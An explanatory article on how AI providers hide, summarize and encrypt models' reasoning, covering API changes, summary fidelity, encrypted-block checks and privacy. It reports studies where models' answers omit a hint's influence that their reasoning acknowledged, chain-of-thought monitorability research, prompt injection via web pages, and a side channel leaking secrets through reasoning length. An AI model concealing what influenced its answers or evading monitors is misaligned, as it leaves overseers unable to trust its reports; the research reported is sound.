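Before reasoning models, developers could shape an answer while the model was generating it. The most familiar control was sampling temperature, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the likelier one to about 94%, and raising it to 2 lowers that token to about 67%. Developers chose low temperatures for consistent output and high ones for variety. OpenAI fixed the temperature at 1 for o1-preview in 2024, and many newer reasoning models reject requests that change it. A plausible reason is that a small change in randomness has far more chances to derail thousands of reasoning tokens than a short reply.

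The table lists the main settings that are no longer available. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* and its guide to thinking describe the restrictions on Claude. Anthropic recommends the replacements in the last two rows, while those in the first three are common workarounds.

| Setting | Earlier use | Models that reject it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | More consistent or more varied output | Many new reasoning models | No exact equivalent; instructions in the prompt, or several requests for variety |
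| Presence and frequency penalties | Less repetition, by making tokens less likely once they have appeared | Grok reasoning models | A request for varied wording |
| Stop strings | Ending the output at a chosen piece of text | Grok reasoning models | Trimming the output in the developer's own code |
| Prefilled start to the answer | Fixing the format, for example with an opening brace for structured data | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Instructions in the system prompt |
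| Forced tool call | Guaranteeing a lookup, or data in a set format | Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | An instruction that names the tool, with a "strict" option for the format; a separate JSON option if only the format matters |

The loss of forced tool calls matters most where an application depends on a particular step. In one of Anthropic's examples, a customer asks an electronics shop's assistant whether they can return headphones after opening the box. The shop wants the assistant to search the help centre before answering any policy question. The developer could force that search with Fable 5, but Fable 5.1 returns an error if the developer tries to. Anthropic suggests instead adding a system message after the customer's question that tells Claude to search first.

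A system message is weaker than the old setting. The strict option ensures that any tool call the model makes has the right format, but the developer's software must check that the search took place. Developers can still forbid tool calls outright.

On the Claude models that still accept forced tool calls, a developer can guarantee that the model calls a tool, but the model does so without thinking first. Anthropic notes that the response starts with the tool call and contains no thinking block.

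Many developers also set a plan in the prompt by asking the model to fill in a "scratchpad" or "reasoning" field before it answered. On Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and several other recent Claude models, such a prompt can now trigger a refusal for trying to extract the model's reasoning, and Anthropic charges for the refusal even if it comes before any output. It suggests that developers instead ask Claude to explain its answer briefly, give its evidence or sum up what it did. None of these requests lets the developer dictate the order in which the model considers a problem, as a scratchpad did.

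## What developers are shown: summaries, empty blocks and progress notes

The leading closed providers show developers at most a summary of a model's reasoning. On most current models, developers have to request the summary, and sometimes they request one and get nothing. Very few people outside the provider can check a summary against the original reasoning.

### How a summary reaches the developer

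Anthropic describes the process in the most detail. A developer who wants a summary sets a field called "display" to "summarized", as in the request for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Four things then happen:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 writes its raw reasoning on Anthropic's servers.
2. A different model condenses that text. This adds little delay, so Anthropic can send the summary piece by piece.
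3. After the last piece of the summary, Anthropic sends the encrypted copy of the full reasoning.
4. Opus 5.5's answer follows. It draws on the full reasoning, because the thinking model never receives the summary.

The summary therefore plays no part in producing the answer, so mistakes in it don't affect the answer. Nor is a correct answer evidence that the summary is accurate. Anthropic writes that summarization "preserves the key ideas" of the thinking, but does not name the model that writes the summaries. Developers cannot get the raw thinking text through any display setting.

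With Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of a summary are more detailed than the rest, which Anthropic considers helpful to developers refining a prompt. Claude Mythos Preview's summaries are condensed from the first token.

Developers using OpenAI's models request a summary by choosing "concise", "detailed" or "auto", which selects the most detailed summarizer available for the model. Some models support only one style, and for the latest models a developer's organization may first have to be verified. In OpenAI's sample, the model answers in six words that the capital of France is Paris, while the summary is about 75 words long. It describes briefly considering mentioning the city's art and culture, then deciding to keep the answer short. The summary is written in the first person, so it is easy to mistake for the model's actual reasoning.

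Google's interface divides a response into steps. Each thinking step includes an encrypted signature, but it includes a summary only if the developer has turned summaries on and there is something to summarize. A summary can contain images as well as text.

SpaceXSI provides summaries of Grok 4.7's reasoning. In its sample, the model works out how fast a projectile hits the ground after being launched from a 45-metre cliff at 30 metres per second. The summary sets out the energy equation, solves it to get 42.4 metres per second and explains why the launch angle makes no difference. A reader could check every line of the summary but could not tell from it whether the raw reasoning went the same way or tried something else first.

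The Google and SpaceXSI guides don't specify what kind of model writes the summaries. They describe no option that would return the raw text, but they don't state outright that developers never get it, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

### What each provider returns

People who use these models can easily mistake a summary for the model's raw reasoning. In a forum thread titled *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, one user thought that Claude's reasoning appeared complete and perfectly legible, and another replied that a summarizer had probably written it. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for finding errors in a model's reasoning, also surveys what providers expose. It lists Claude Opus 4 as returning raw reasoning to developers, but Anthropic's documentation describes that text as a summary. The confusion may arise because few of Claude 4's thought processes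 were long enough to need condensing, only about 5% by Anthropic's 2025 estimate.

The table follows the providers' own documentation for closed models and *When the Chain Breaks* for the open-weight ones.

| Provider and models | Returned by default | Available on request | Never returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 and later models | Answer, thinking block with no readable text, encrypted copy | Summary; on some models, progress notes alone | Raw reasoning |
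| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, with thinking on | Answer, summary, encrypted copy | Empty block in place of the summary | Raw reasoning |
| OpenAI: reasoning models | Answer; encrypted copy if OpenAI does not store the response | Summary, where the model supports it | Raw reasoning |
| Google: Gemini thinking models | Answer, encrypted signature | Summary | Raw reasoning (no option described) |
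| SpaceXSI: Grok 4.7 | Answer, summary, encrypted copy | – | Raw reasoning (no option described) |
| Open-weight: DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.5, Mistral's Magistral | Answer, raw reasoning | – | Nothing |

The Grok entry rests on SpaceXSI's sample code, which receives a summary without any field that asks for one.

The first two rows differ only in the default, but this affects developers who upgrade. Suppose an application uses Opus 4.6 with thinking on and shows users the summaries. If the developer changes only the model's name to Opus 4.7, the request still works but the summaries disappear. No error appears, because an empty block is a valid response.

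Anthropic argues that the new default is faster. If an application never shows the thinking to its users, the server can skip sending it and start sending the answer sooner.

### When less text arrives than expected

A developer who has turned summaries on can still receive an empty block, or no block at all. Claude produces no thinking block when it skips thinking on a simple request, whatever the display setting. Google says a summary may be absent if the model reasoned too little for one, or if the thinking was not text but, for example, an image. These cases are harmless because little or no text is missing.

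Anthropic sometimes redacts parts of Claude's reasoning for safety and returns a separate "redacted_thinking" block, which contains only encrypted data, with no readable explanation. An ordinary empty block usually results from the developer's own setting or the default, whereas a redacted block results from Anthropic's safety judgement about that particular reasoning. Software that looks only for ordinary thinking blocks will miss redacted ones.

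Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also sells developers access to Claude, and its documentation is more cautious about what the display setting achieves. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, some models accept a request for summaries but return no thinking text, while others return no thinking block. AWS advises developers to check whether the response contains thinking text instead of assuming that an accepted request produced some.

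Missing summaries were a practical problem for Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights and used three different prompts to ask it to assess each case and predict the ruling. The first prompt gave basic instructions, the second included an expert's description of how to reason about such cases, and the third had the model derive a method from the court's guide.

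| Prompt | Average reasoning tokens | Average tokens in the answer | Cases with an empty summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 1,709 | 1,341 | 50% |
| Expert's method | 2,016 | 963 | 20% |
| Method derived from the court's guide | 3,550 | 1,230 | 7% |

Empty summaries became rarer as the reasoning grew longer, which fits Google's explanation that short reasoning may produce no summary. But 1,709 tokens is well over a thousand words of English, which is long enough to summarize. Some runs of the third prompt also used a higher effort setting, so the prompt alone may not explain its low rate of empty summaries. These results cover one model on one kind of legal task, so they can't establish how often empty summaries occur elsewhere.

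The researchers graded only the legal assessments in GPT-5.4's answers. Some summaries were empty, and they considered the rest too compressed and possibly unfaithful to score. They noted that an empty summary reflects what OpenAI discloses and doesn't mean the model reasoned little.

### Notes between tool calls

An agent that edits files or searches the web may work for many minutes before giving a final answer. Models often write short remarks as they work, such as a note that they are about to open a file. With Claude Fable 5, these remarks became part of the hidden material.

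A developer's post from June 2026, *Fable 5 as an agent*, describes how the change was discovered. Text the model wrote mid-task was arriving as thinking instead of ordinary text, and saved copies of the raw responses confirmed that the server had sent it that way. The developer found the explanation in Amazon's guide but not in Anthropic's documentation.

According to AWS, once a conversation contains the result of a tool call, the server summarizes what Fable 5 writes between further calls and returns the summary in a thinking block. Developers cannot opt out of this, and under the default display setting the block's text is empty. Remarks before the first tool call and some short later ones stay unchanged, and the final answer remains ordinary text.

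This affects more than private reasoning, because remarks between tool calls may include information intended for the user, such as a warning about a file the model is going to change. If the final message leaves the warning out, the user may never see it. According to the developer's post, only the text at the end of a turn is guaranteed to be the model's exact words.

Anthropic has since made these remarks a documented feature called progress updates, which it describes as notes for the person watching the agent, distinct from reasoning. Before each tool call, the model writes one note or none. A new display setting, "updates", keeps the reasoning hidden and returns readable notes. In one example, the model writes that a program never renews an expired login token and that it is about to edit the file responsible. Anthropic introduced the readable notes with Claude Fable 5.1, and the setting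 is still in beta.

Even under this setting, the developer receives a summary of the note, usually a sentence or two, but pays for the full note. "Summarized" returns text for both the reasoning and the notes, but the developer can't tell which is which. "Updates" identifies the notes by leaving everything else blank, and no setting returns both the reasoning and the notes with labels.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 returns readable progress notes without the beta setting when developers use "between_tools", a setting that turns off its thinking before the answer. Developers therefore see more text at the lowest level of thinking than at the default.

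The notes are also an unreliable sign that an agent is still working. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1へのプロンプト*, the Japanese edition of its prompting guide for that model, says that Fable 5.1 writes fewer notes than Fable 5 during long runs of tool calls, especially at high effort, so the agent can seem silent to users for minutes at a time. The guide first suggests checking whether the application is receiving the notes, since they are empty by default.

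If a response hits a limit soon after a tool call, a fixed sentence about the interruption can replace the unfinished part. An application that treats every note as a report from the model will show that sentence as if the model had written it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 instead send progress notes as ordinary messages labelled "commentary", and label the completed answer "final_answer". If a developer sends the conversation back without these labels, the progress notes can be mistaken for final answers. Developers can also ask for a short opening remark before the deeper reasoning starts, so that users have something to read while they wait.

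These notes don't replace a reasoning summary. The model writes them to inform a reader. A user can learn from a note which file the agent is editing, but the note may leave out the doubts or rejected alternatives that would explain the edit.

### Asking the model to repeat its reasoning

On several recent Claude models, responding to an empty block by asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer can trigger the same refusal as a scratchpad prompt. The refusal carries the category "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists this kind of refusal among the differences between Claude Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.8, and the refusal now also applies to Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the later Fable models. Anthropic tells developers to read the thinking blocks instead, which contain a summary if the developer has asked for one.

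These refusals are easy to miss. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a refusal arrives with status code 200, the web's standard code for a successful request. Refused requests in a batch are also listed as "succeeded". An old prompt that asks for step-by-step thoughts could start to fail after an upgrade without any rise in the developer's error charts. To notice the refusals, the developer has to check the field that gives the reason the response ended.

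Resending the same request to the same model usually produces another refusal. Developers can remove or reword the part that triggered it, or try a different model.

Even if a model complied, it might not reveal what the developer wanted to know. It would be writing a new text for a reader, and such texts often omit things that appear in the model's reasoning.

### What is lost without the reasoning

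*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured this gap in 12 open-weight models, where researchers can read both the reasoning and the answer. The test gives a model a question with a misleading hint. If the hint changes the model's answer, the researchers check whether the model acknowledges the hint's influence, first in its reasoning and then in its answer.

When the reasoning acknowledged the hint, the answer did not mention it 55.4% of the time. The rate was above 90% for two models, Step-3.5-Flash and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Some of Step-3.5-Flash's answers were cut short, which modestly raised its rate. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had an influence, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

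These figures allow a rough estimate of what a summary could add. Take 100 cases in which the hint changed the answer. About 12 contain no acknowledgement anywhere. Assume that the other 88 all have one in the reasoning, which is roughly right because models rarely mentioned a hint only in the answer. The answer repeats the acknowledgement in about 39 of them and leaves it out in the other 49. If a summarizer keeps a share *s* of those 49 acknowledgements, then:

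Cases visible to a reader of the answer and summary = 39 + 49*s*

An empty block gives *s* = 0, so the reader can detect the hint's influence in 39 cases. A summarizer that kept every acknowledgement would raise that to 88, and one that kept half would raise it to about 64. No closed provider has published *s* for its summarizer. An acknowledgement may be a single remark in pages of calculation, so a summarizer could keep the main argument and still drop that remark.

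The test covers one kind of influence on open-weight models, and the numbers for Claude or GPT-6 could be quite different. But it shows that an answer is a poor replacement for the reasoning, even when both are in the same response.

### How much a summary preserves

There is little direct evidence on closed models. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary. It also reports that a manual comparison of 33 mathematics examples from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol found some distortions, including summaries that described checking an answer as deriving it independently.

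*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) summarizes a second study, by Algaba and colleagues, which tested how much summaries and fuller reasoning traces help a reader predict whether an answer is correct. The benefit reportedly varied substantially with how capable the reader was and whether the reader could see the original prompt. This makes sense, because a strong reader with the prompt can often solve the problem unaided and so needs a summary less. It also makes the findings harder to apply, since no single number can express how informative a summary is. A provider that tested its summaries with a weak reader could report a large benefit that disappeared with a stronger one.

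Research on shorter reasoning offers indirect evidence about compression. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared models before and after training that shortened their reasoning. It measured faithfulness by testing whether the reasoning predicted the model's answers to related questions. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from the text it reads. The paper measured this by testing whether the reasoning revealed that a deliberate change to the question had influenced the answer.

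Faithfulness fell in most cases, but some training methods shortened the reasoning by 40 to 65% without making it less faithful, and in one case faithfulness improved. Monitorability was mostly preserved. Where it fell, the drop depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's, not on its absolute length.

If the same pattern held for summaries, twenty pages condensed into one could lose more than two paragraphs condensed into one. A developer who sees only the summary can't tell from its length how much was cut, but comparing it with the reasoning token count would give a rough idea. A summary one-fifth as long as the original is 80% shorter, which is a larger cut than those that left faithfulness intact.

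The comparison has a serious weakness, however. A model that has learned to reason briefly still uses its short text to reach the answer, so training penalizes it for leaving out a step it needs. A summarizer works on reasoning that has already produced the answer, so it can omit or rearrange steps without affecting that answer. The study therefore shows that shorter reasoning can remain informative, but not that a separate summarizer keeps the right parts.

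Summaries can increase people's trust in a model without improving their decisions. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten problems in the style of the American law school admission test with help from a language model. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw the full reasoning before the answer, and a third saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning beside it. People with summaries performed about as well as those who saw only the answer, but trusted the model more. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked a convenient result afterwards.

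The experiment used logic problems, which are very different from debugging software, and it did not test whether summaries help developers find out why a model misread a prompt. Still, an application that shows summaries to make its users more careful may make them more trusting instead.

### Why the comparison is hard for outsiders

To measure what the summarizer loses, a researcher would give a closed model questions with misleading hints and find the cases where a hint changed the answer. They would then compare how often the raw reasoning and the summary acknowledged the hint.

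A researcher who sees only the summaries can run only half of this experiment. Suppose the hint changes 100 answers and 30 of the summaries mention it. If the summarizer invents nothing, the raw reasoning mentioned the hint in at least 30 cases. In the other 70, the researcher can't tell whether the model never mentioned the hint, which would be unfaithful reasoning, or mentioned it and the summarizer left it out, which would be a faulty summary.

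Open-weight models supply raw reasoning, but they don't come with Anthropic's or OpenAI's summarizer. Researchers can summarize that reasoning with their own model, but this tests their method, not the provider's. Providers return an encrypted copy of their models' reasoning without a way to decrypt it, so outsiders have no approved way to check the summaries against it.

Summaries also hide how legible the original reasoning is. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that when OpenAI published excerpts from its agents' reasoning in a report on misaligned behaviour, it printed plain-language interpretations beside them. If raw reasoning is drifting away from ordinary English, a fluent summary will make it look more readable than it is.

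Davies and Bearman argue that third parties need the raw text to reproduce the scores providers publish about their models' reasoning. A few have had access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received raw reasoning from several providers under agreed terms for a pilot risk assessment, and Google DeepMind has said it may grant access for specific purposes. Davies and Bearman recommend giving governments, accredited researchers and other qualified outsiders unsummarized reasoning through a programming interface. They accept that full public access could help competitors train their own models and could expose dangerous information.

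They also propose five things for providers to report: how much access outsiders have to the reasoning, how readable it is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour a monitor misses, and how much the reasoning improves the monitor's performance. None covers the accuracy of summaries, which are the only account of the reasoning that most developers see.

Providers could fill that gap without releasing any raw text. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already report how well a monitor performs when given only a model's actions, only its reasoning, or both. They could run the same tests with summaries in place of the reasoning and publish the difference in detection rates.

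## How hidden reasoning is carried between calls in encrypted form

Developers cannot read the encrypted copy of a model's reasoning, but they often have to keep it and send it back. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so it loses any earlier reasoning that the next request leaves out. On the newest models, providers also check where each encrypted copy came from, and an ordinary edit to an old message can make later reasoning unusable.

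### Why the model needs its reasoning back

When a model calls a tool, it stops partway through its response. The developer's software runs the tool and sends the result in a new call to the model, which then continues. For example, an agent investigating a crash might consider three causes in its hidden reasoning, rule out two, and request a log file to test the third. If the next call contains only the request and the log, the model has no record of what it was looking for or which causes it had ruled out.

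OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) reported that sending the reasoning back improved results by about 3% on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems. The gain is modest and comes from OpenAI's own tests of early 2025 models. Agents now work through much longer chains of calls, so sending the reasoning back may matter more now.

Providers differ in how long their models keep using the reasoning. A *turn* runs from the user's message to the model's final answer and can include many tool calls. By default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 use only the current turn's reasoning, while the GPT-5.6 models also use reasoning from earlier turns. Anthropic made the same change with Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 5.5.

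Reasoning that stays in the conversation is billed more than once. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, 20,000 tokens of reasoning cost 80 cents when the model writes them. Each later request that includes them costs another 16 cents, or 0.4 cents if they are still in the prompt cache.

By default, OpenAI stores the reasoning on its own servers, and developers can continue a conversation by giving the ID of the previous response. But some customers have compliance rules that require zero data retention, which means OpenAI can't keep their data after a call. The developer then has to hold the reasoning between calls, and OpenAI encrypts it so that developers can't read it. When the developer sends it back, OpenAI decrypts it in memory, uses it for the next response and discards it without writing it to disk.

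### One question in two calls

OpenAI's 2025 guide shows the full exchange for a question about today's weather in Paris. The sample uses the o3 model with storage turned off.

1. The developer sends the question and a description of a weather tool, which needs a latitude and a longitude.
2. The model reasons about the question, writes a tool request with the coordinates of Paris, and stops.
3. OpenAI returns the tool request and an encrypted copy of the reasoning. There is no answer yet.
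4. The developer's software runs the tool. The sample code uses a made-up result of 20°C.
5. The developer makes a second call with the question, the encrypted reasoning and the tool request in their original order, and adds the result at the end.
6. OpenAI's server decrypts the reasoning and puts it back in its place. The model continues from there and answers that it is about 20°C in Paris.

OpenAI acknowledges that a model would probably get this question right without its earlier reasoning. An agent that makes hundreds of calls follows the same steps each time, and encrypted blocks accumulate in its stored history.

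The other providers have their own versions:

| Provider | Name for the encrypted reasoning | If the developer doesn't send it back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Encrypted content | The model continues without it |
| Anthropic | Signature | Breaks the rules during tool use; allowed otherwise |
| Google (Gemini 3) | Thought signature | An error during tool use and image generation; weaker answers in ordinary chat |
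| SpaceXSI (Grok 4.7) | Encrypted content | Software keeps working, because SpaceXSI also stores the reasoning by default |

Google began enforcing the return of these signatures with Gemini 3, according to Basu Mallick and Schmid. Google's standard software libraries, like those of some other providers, handle them automatically, so many developers never notice the blocks.

The name "signature" is misleading because a digital signature normally accompanies a readable text and proves who wrote it, whereas Anthropic's signature field contains the encrypted reasoning itself. If a developer enters text in the empty text field beside it, Anthropic's server ignores that text and uses the encrypted copy.

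Developers can't repair an encrypted reasoning block that stops working. On 23 January 2026, Anthropic's servers rejected blocks when developers moved conversations between its own interface and the Amazon and Google clouds. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026), the company fixed the fault that morning, but responses from an eight-hour window could still cause errors if developers later sent them to a different platform.

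### What Green's tests found

In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green tested how well this arrangement protects the reasoning, and published the results in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, on Cryptography Engineering. He could not read any of the blocks, and the servers rejected blocks whose encrypted contents had been altered. But an unaltered block worked in a different session, and even in a different customer's account. OpenAI's servers also accepted blocks that a different model had produced, while Anthropic's were stricter.

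Green inferred that each provider probably used a single key for all of its customers' reasoning. Anyone who obtained that key could read every block they acquired, whereas separate keys for each account would limit the damage. This matters most to customers with zero data retention, who chose it to limit their exposure.

A server can accept a block without the model using it, and in most of the tests the reused blocks had no visible effect. In one test, however, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one account, and the number appeared without prompting after the block was copied into a new session on another account. Green could not turn this into a reliable way to extract secrets. When the original instructions told the model to keep something secret, it mostly did so in the new session too.

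Green also warned that an application might let outsiders insert data into a conversation in the provider's own format. The outsiders could then add reasoning from elsewhere, which would affect the model unpredictably.

The other finding, which does not depend on the encryption, is that measuring how much a model reasons can reveal a secret the model never mentions, if the amount of reasoning depends on that secret. An encrypted block gets longer as the model reasons more, so its size shows roughly how much the model reasoned. The reasoning token count and the response time show the same thing.

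For example, a shop might give its assistant a list of customers under investigation for fraud and tell it never to mention the list. If the model's reasoning is much longer for orders from those customers, a slow reply is a clue that a customer is on the list. In Green's tests, a secret did not appear in the model's visible answers, but Green recovered it by comparing the amount of reasoning over repeated trials. Green had designed the tests so that the secret greatly changed the length of the reasoning, and called the set-up "absurd".

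The larger that difference is, the more serious the leak. In ngrok's test of Gemini 4 Carbon, a single token count would have been enough to distinguish the high setting from medium. A secret that changed the length by a few percent would be much harder to detect, because runs on identical input vary by more than that.

Green reported both findings to the providers. OpenAI said it could not reproduce them, and Green sent the test scripts too late. Anthropic saw no security implications in either finding, though it said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green found Anthropic's decision reasonable but thought providers should stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts, without waiting for someone to find a harmful use.

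Better encryption would not stop secrets from leaking through the length of the reasoning. Even if a provider padded every block to the same size, users could still estimate the length from the reasoning token count it reports for billing or from the response time. Green suggested having the model check whether it is allowed to think about something before it starts, but that check often requires reasoning too. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the secret out of the prompt. The shop, for example, could use ordinary code to compare orders with the fraud list after the model has replied.

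### Checks on the text, model, account and user

Anthropic and OpenAI have since restricted where a block of encrypted reasoning can be used. They describe the restrictions as safeguards against distillation, in which someone trains another model on the outputs of theirs.

Anthropic now ties each block to its *prefix*, which is everything before it: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool descriptions and all earlier messages. According to *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's notice to customers, the rule applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 on Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there.

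With Fable 5.1, Anthropic recorded mismatches from older accounts but did not act on them by default. A developer with an old account could therefore test a tool successfully and release it, but customers who ran it with their own new Claude accounts would get errors.

OpenAI introduced its own prefix check with GPT-6.2. The table lists the main reasons a block can stop working at each company.

| What differs | Anthropic | OpenAI |
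|---|---|---|
| Earlier text | Returns an error, or drops the block if the developer prefers | Drops the block on GPT-6.2 and later |
| Model | Drops blocks that the new model cannot read | Drops the block after a switch to another model family or to a less capable model |
| Account | Drops blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in any unlinked account | Drops blocks from another organization, or from another workspace under a different user |
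| End user | No separate check described | Drops the block on GPT-6.2 and later if the user's label has changed |
| Turn | Ignores earlier turns on older models | Ignores earlier turns by default on models before GPT-5.6 |

When a conversation changes models, reasoning can usually move to a more capable model but not to a less capable one. On Anthropic's own interface, Fable 5.2 can read reasoning from Opus 5.5, but not the reverse. The developer's stored copy stays intact, so if the conversation returns to Fable 5.2, that model can read its own blocks again. For this reason, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a documentation page with the same title as the notice, advises developers to keep sending the whole history even when the current model can't use all of it.

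OpenAI's check on end users uses a label, called a safety identifier, that the developer may attach to each user's requests. The block passes if both requests have the same label or neither has one. It fails if only one has a label, so a developer who starts labelling users loses the earlier reasoning in conversations already under way.

Anthropic may also ignore a block that came from another account if that account is no longer in good standing. The request still succeeds, but the model answers without the reasoning in that block.

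These rules prevent much of the reuse that Green demonstrated. Where the prefix check applies, a block no longer works in an unrelated conversation, and a block from Fable 5.2 has no effect in another user's account. But Anthropic's account check does not cover Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. The rules also do not show whether either provider has stopped using a single key, because a server could decrypt every block with the same key and then refuse those from the wrong account. None of the changes affects the leak through length.

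### What happens when a developer shortens an old message

Suppose an agent on Fable 5.2 has made 30 calls to investigate a fault. After the twelfth call, it received a long log file. To save space, the developer's software replaces the log with a two-line summary before the thirty-first call.

The model wrote its reasoning in calls 13 to 30 after receiving the full log. If there is one block per call, those 18 blocks no longer match the text before them, even though the developer has not changed the blocks. The reasoning from the first 12 calls is still valid because it came before the log.

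Anthropic rejects the request with status code 400, the web's standard code for a bad request. The error message says "The block is bound to a different conversation" and gives the position of the block. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, it may also name what changed, such as the system prompt or the first message that differs. Sending the same request again produces the same error. To continue without the original log, the developer has two options:

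- **Let Anthropic drop the blocks.** A setting called "drop_block", still in beta, tells the server to remove the first mismatched block and all the reasoning after it. The response lists what the server removed.
- **Remove them in the developer's own code.** The developer deletes the block named in the error and every later thinking block, including redacted ones, but keeps the messages and tool calls.

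Either way, the agent loses the reasoning from 18 calls and may have to redo some of it, although the record of its actions remains. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can significantly increase output tokens and recommends doing so only until the developer has fixed the code.

On GPT-6.2 the same edit causes no error. OpenAI drops the affected reasoning, the request succeeds, and the response's "input_transformations" field lists the reason as "prefix_mismatch". A developer who doesn't read that field may notice only that the agent has started to repeat itself. OpenAI's check is also looser than Anthropic's. A developer can delete an entire old message without triggering a mismatch as long as the remaining messages stay the same, whereas Anthropic counts the deletion as a change.

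Many routine practices cause the same problem on Claude. Some applications rebuild the system prompt for every request, for instance to include the current time. Others add a reminder for one turn and then delete it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* adds that on Fable 5.2, it also counts as an edit if an external server supplies the agent's tools and updates its list during a conversation.

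Long-running agents also need *compaction*, which replaces old messages with a summary so that the conversation fits within the model's limits. OpenRouter, another gateway service, explains that sending only a summary and the new user message never causes a mismatch, because the request contains no old reasoning. If the developer also keeps the most recent messages word for word, the reasoning in them may fail the check, because it originally followed the full text rather than the summary.

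Anthropic offers alternatives for most of these edits. Its servers can do the compaction, and developers can add instructions or change tools partway through a conversation without rewriting anything earlier. A beta feature also provides temporary reminders, which stay in the stored history but stop reaching the model after their turn. Developers can therefore manage long conversations without losing the model's reasoning, but only through operations that Anthropic provides.

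OpenClaw, a framework for running agents, normally removes blank messages when it sends a conversation back. But if a blank message from the model carries a provider's signature, OpenClaw keeps it byte for byte, including the spaces, so that later reasoning still matches the text before it.

When developers use a gateway, the company that serves the request may or may not enforce the check. OpenRouter passes any error on to the developer and does not remove blocks itself. It suggests running a test session with "drop_block" turned on and logging everything the server removes. The session runs without interruption, and the log shows which of the developer's edits would otherwise cause errors.

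### Stored text that a firm cannot inspect

A firm that saves its conversations also saves the encrypted reasoning in them. Anthropic acknowledges in its notice that thinking blocks can contain private information that someone inspecting the transcript will not see.

A clinic might use an AI assistant to help patients book appointments. A patient asks to move a scan and mentions feeling sick in the mornings. In its hidden reasoning, the model considers whether the patient might be pregnant, decides that this doesn't matter for the booking and leaves it out of the answer. The clinic's database now contains an encrypted block with a guess about the patient's health that nobody at the clinic asked for or can read. If the patient requests a copy of everything the clinic holds about them, the clinic can hand over the block but cannot say what is in it.

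The clinic could search its visible messages for a name or an address and delete it, but it cannot search the encrypted thinking blocks. Anthropic therefore advises developers who remove personal data from a conversation to also remove every thinking block after the first place where the data appears. If the patient gave their address in the third of 20 messages, the clinic would have to delete all the reasoning after that message, including reasoning unrelated to the address.

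This advice works for facts that someone typed. The guess about pregnancy doesn't appear in any visible message, so the clinic doesn't know where to start deleting. It would have to delete all of the encrypted reasoning to be sure of removing such guesses. Doing so does little harm once a conversation is over, since Anthropic strictly requires the blocks only while the model is using tools.

Anthropic gives the same advice for secrets and for *injected text*, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page for an agent to read. A developer who discovers the instruction can delete the page from the history, but the model may have repeated the instruction in its reasoning. Sending that reasoning back would then give the model the instruction again.

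The prefix check can help, because editing the message that contained the address makes the later blocks fail. On older Claude accounts without the check, those blocks keep working unless the developer removes them. They can also keep working on GPT-6.2 if the developer deletes a whole message, since deletion alone doesn't trigger the mismatch. In either case, a model could mention an address that the firm believes it has deleted.

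If the clinic's transcripts leaked, the account check would stop a stranger from using another account to have Fable 5.2 read the reasoning in them. Anthropic gives this as one purpose of the check. The check does not help the clinic find out what it has stored, because only the provider can decrypt the blocks.

A provider may also keep a copy of the reasoning it returns in encrypted form. SpaceXSI returns encrypted reasoning with every Grok 4.7 response from its Responses interface, whether or not the developer asks for it, but stores the reasoning on its servers unless the developer explicitly requests the encrypted version.

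Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and offers them under its older zero-retention agreements only with express authorization. A clinic that can't accept this has to choose another model, such as Opus 5.5, which is available under those agreements.

Encryption now covers more than a model's own reasoning. SpaceXSI encrypts the outputs of tools that run on its servers. Anthropic's "advisor" feature lets one model consult another during a task, and when Fable 5.2 is the advisor, the developer receives its advice in encrypted form. A firm that uses these features may store search results and advice about its customers that it can't read.

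## Why providers hide the reasoning, and the objections

OpenAI said in September 2024 that it hid o1's reasoning so that it could monitor the text, keep users from seeing it unfiltered, and protect a competitive advantage. Providers have since also cited concerns about distillation, misuse and private information. Some of these reasons support hiding the text from almost everyone outside the company, while others support much narrower limits.

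### The monitoring argument

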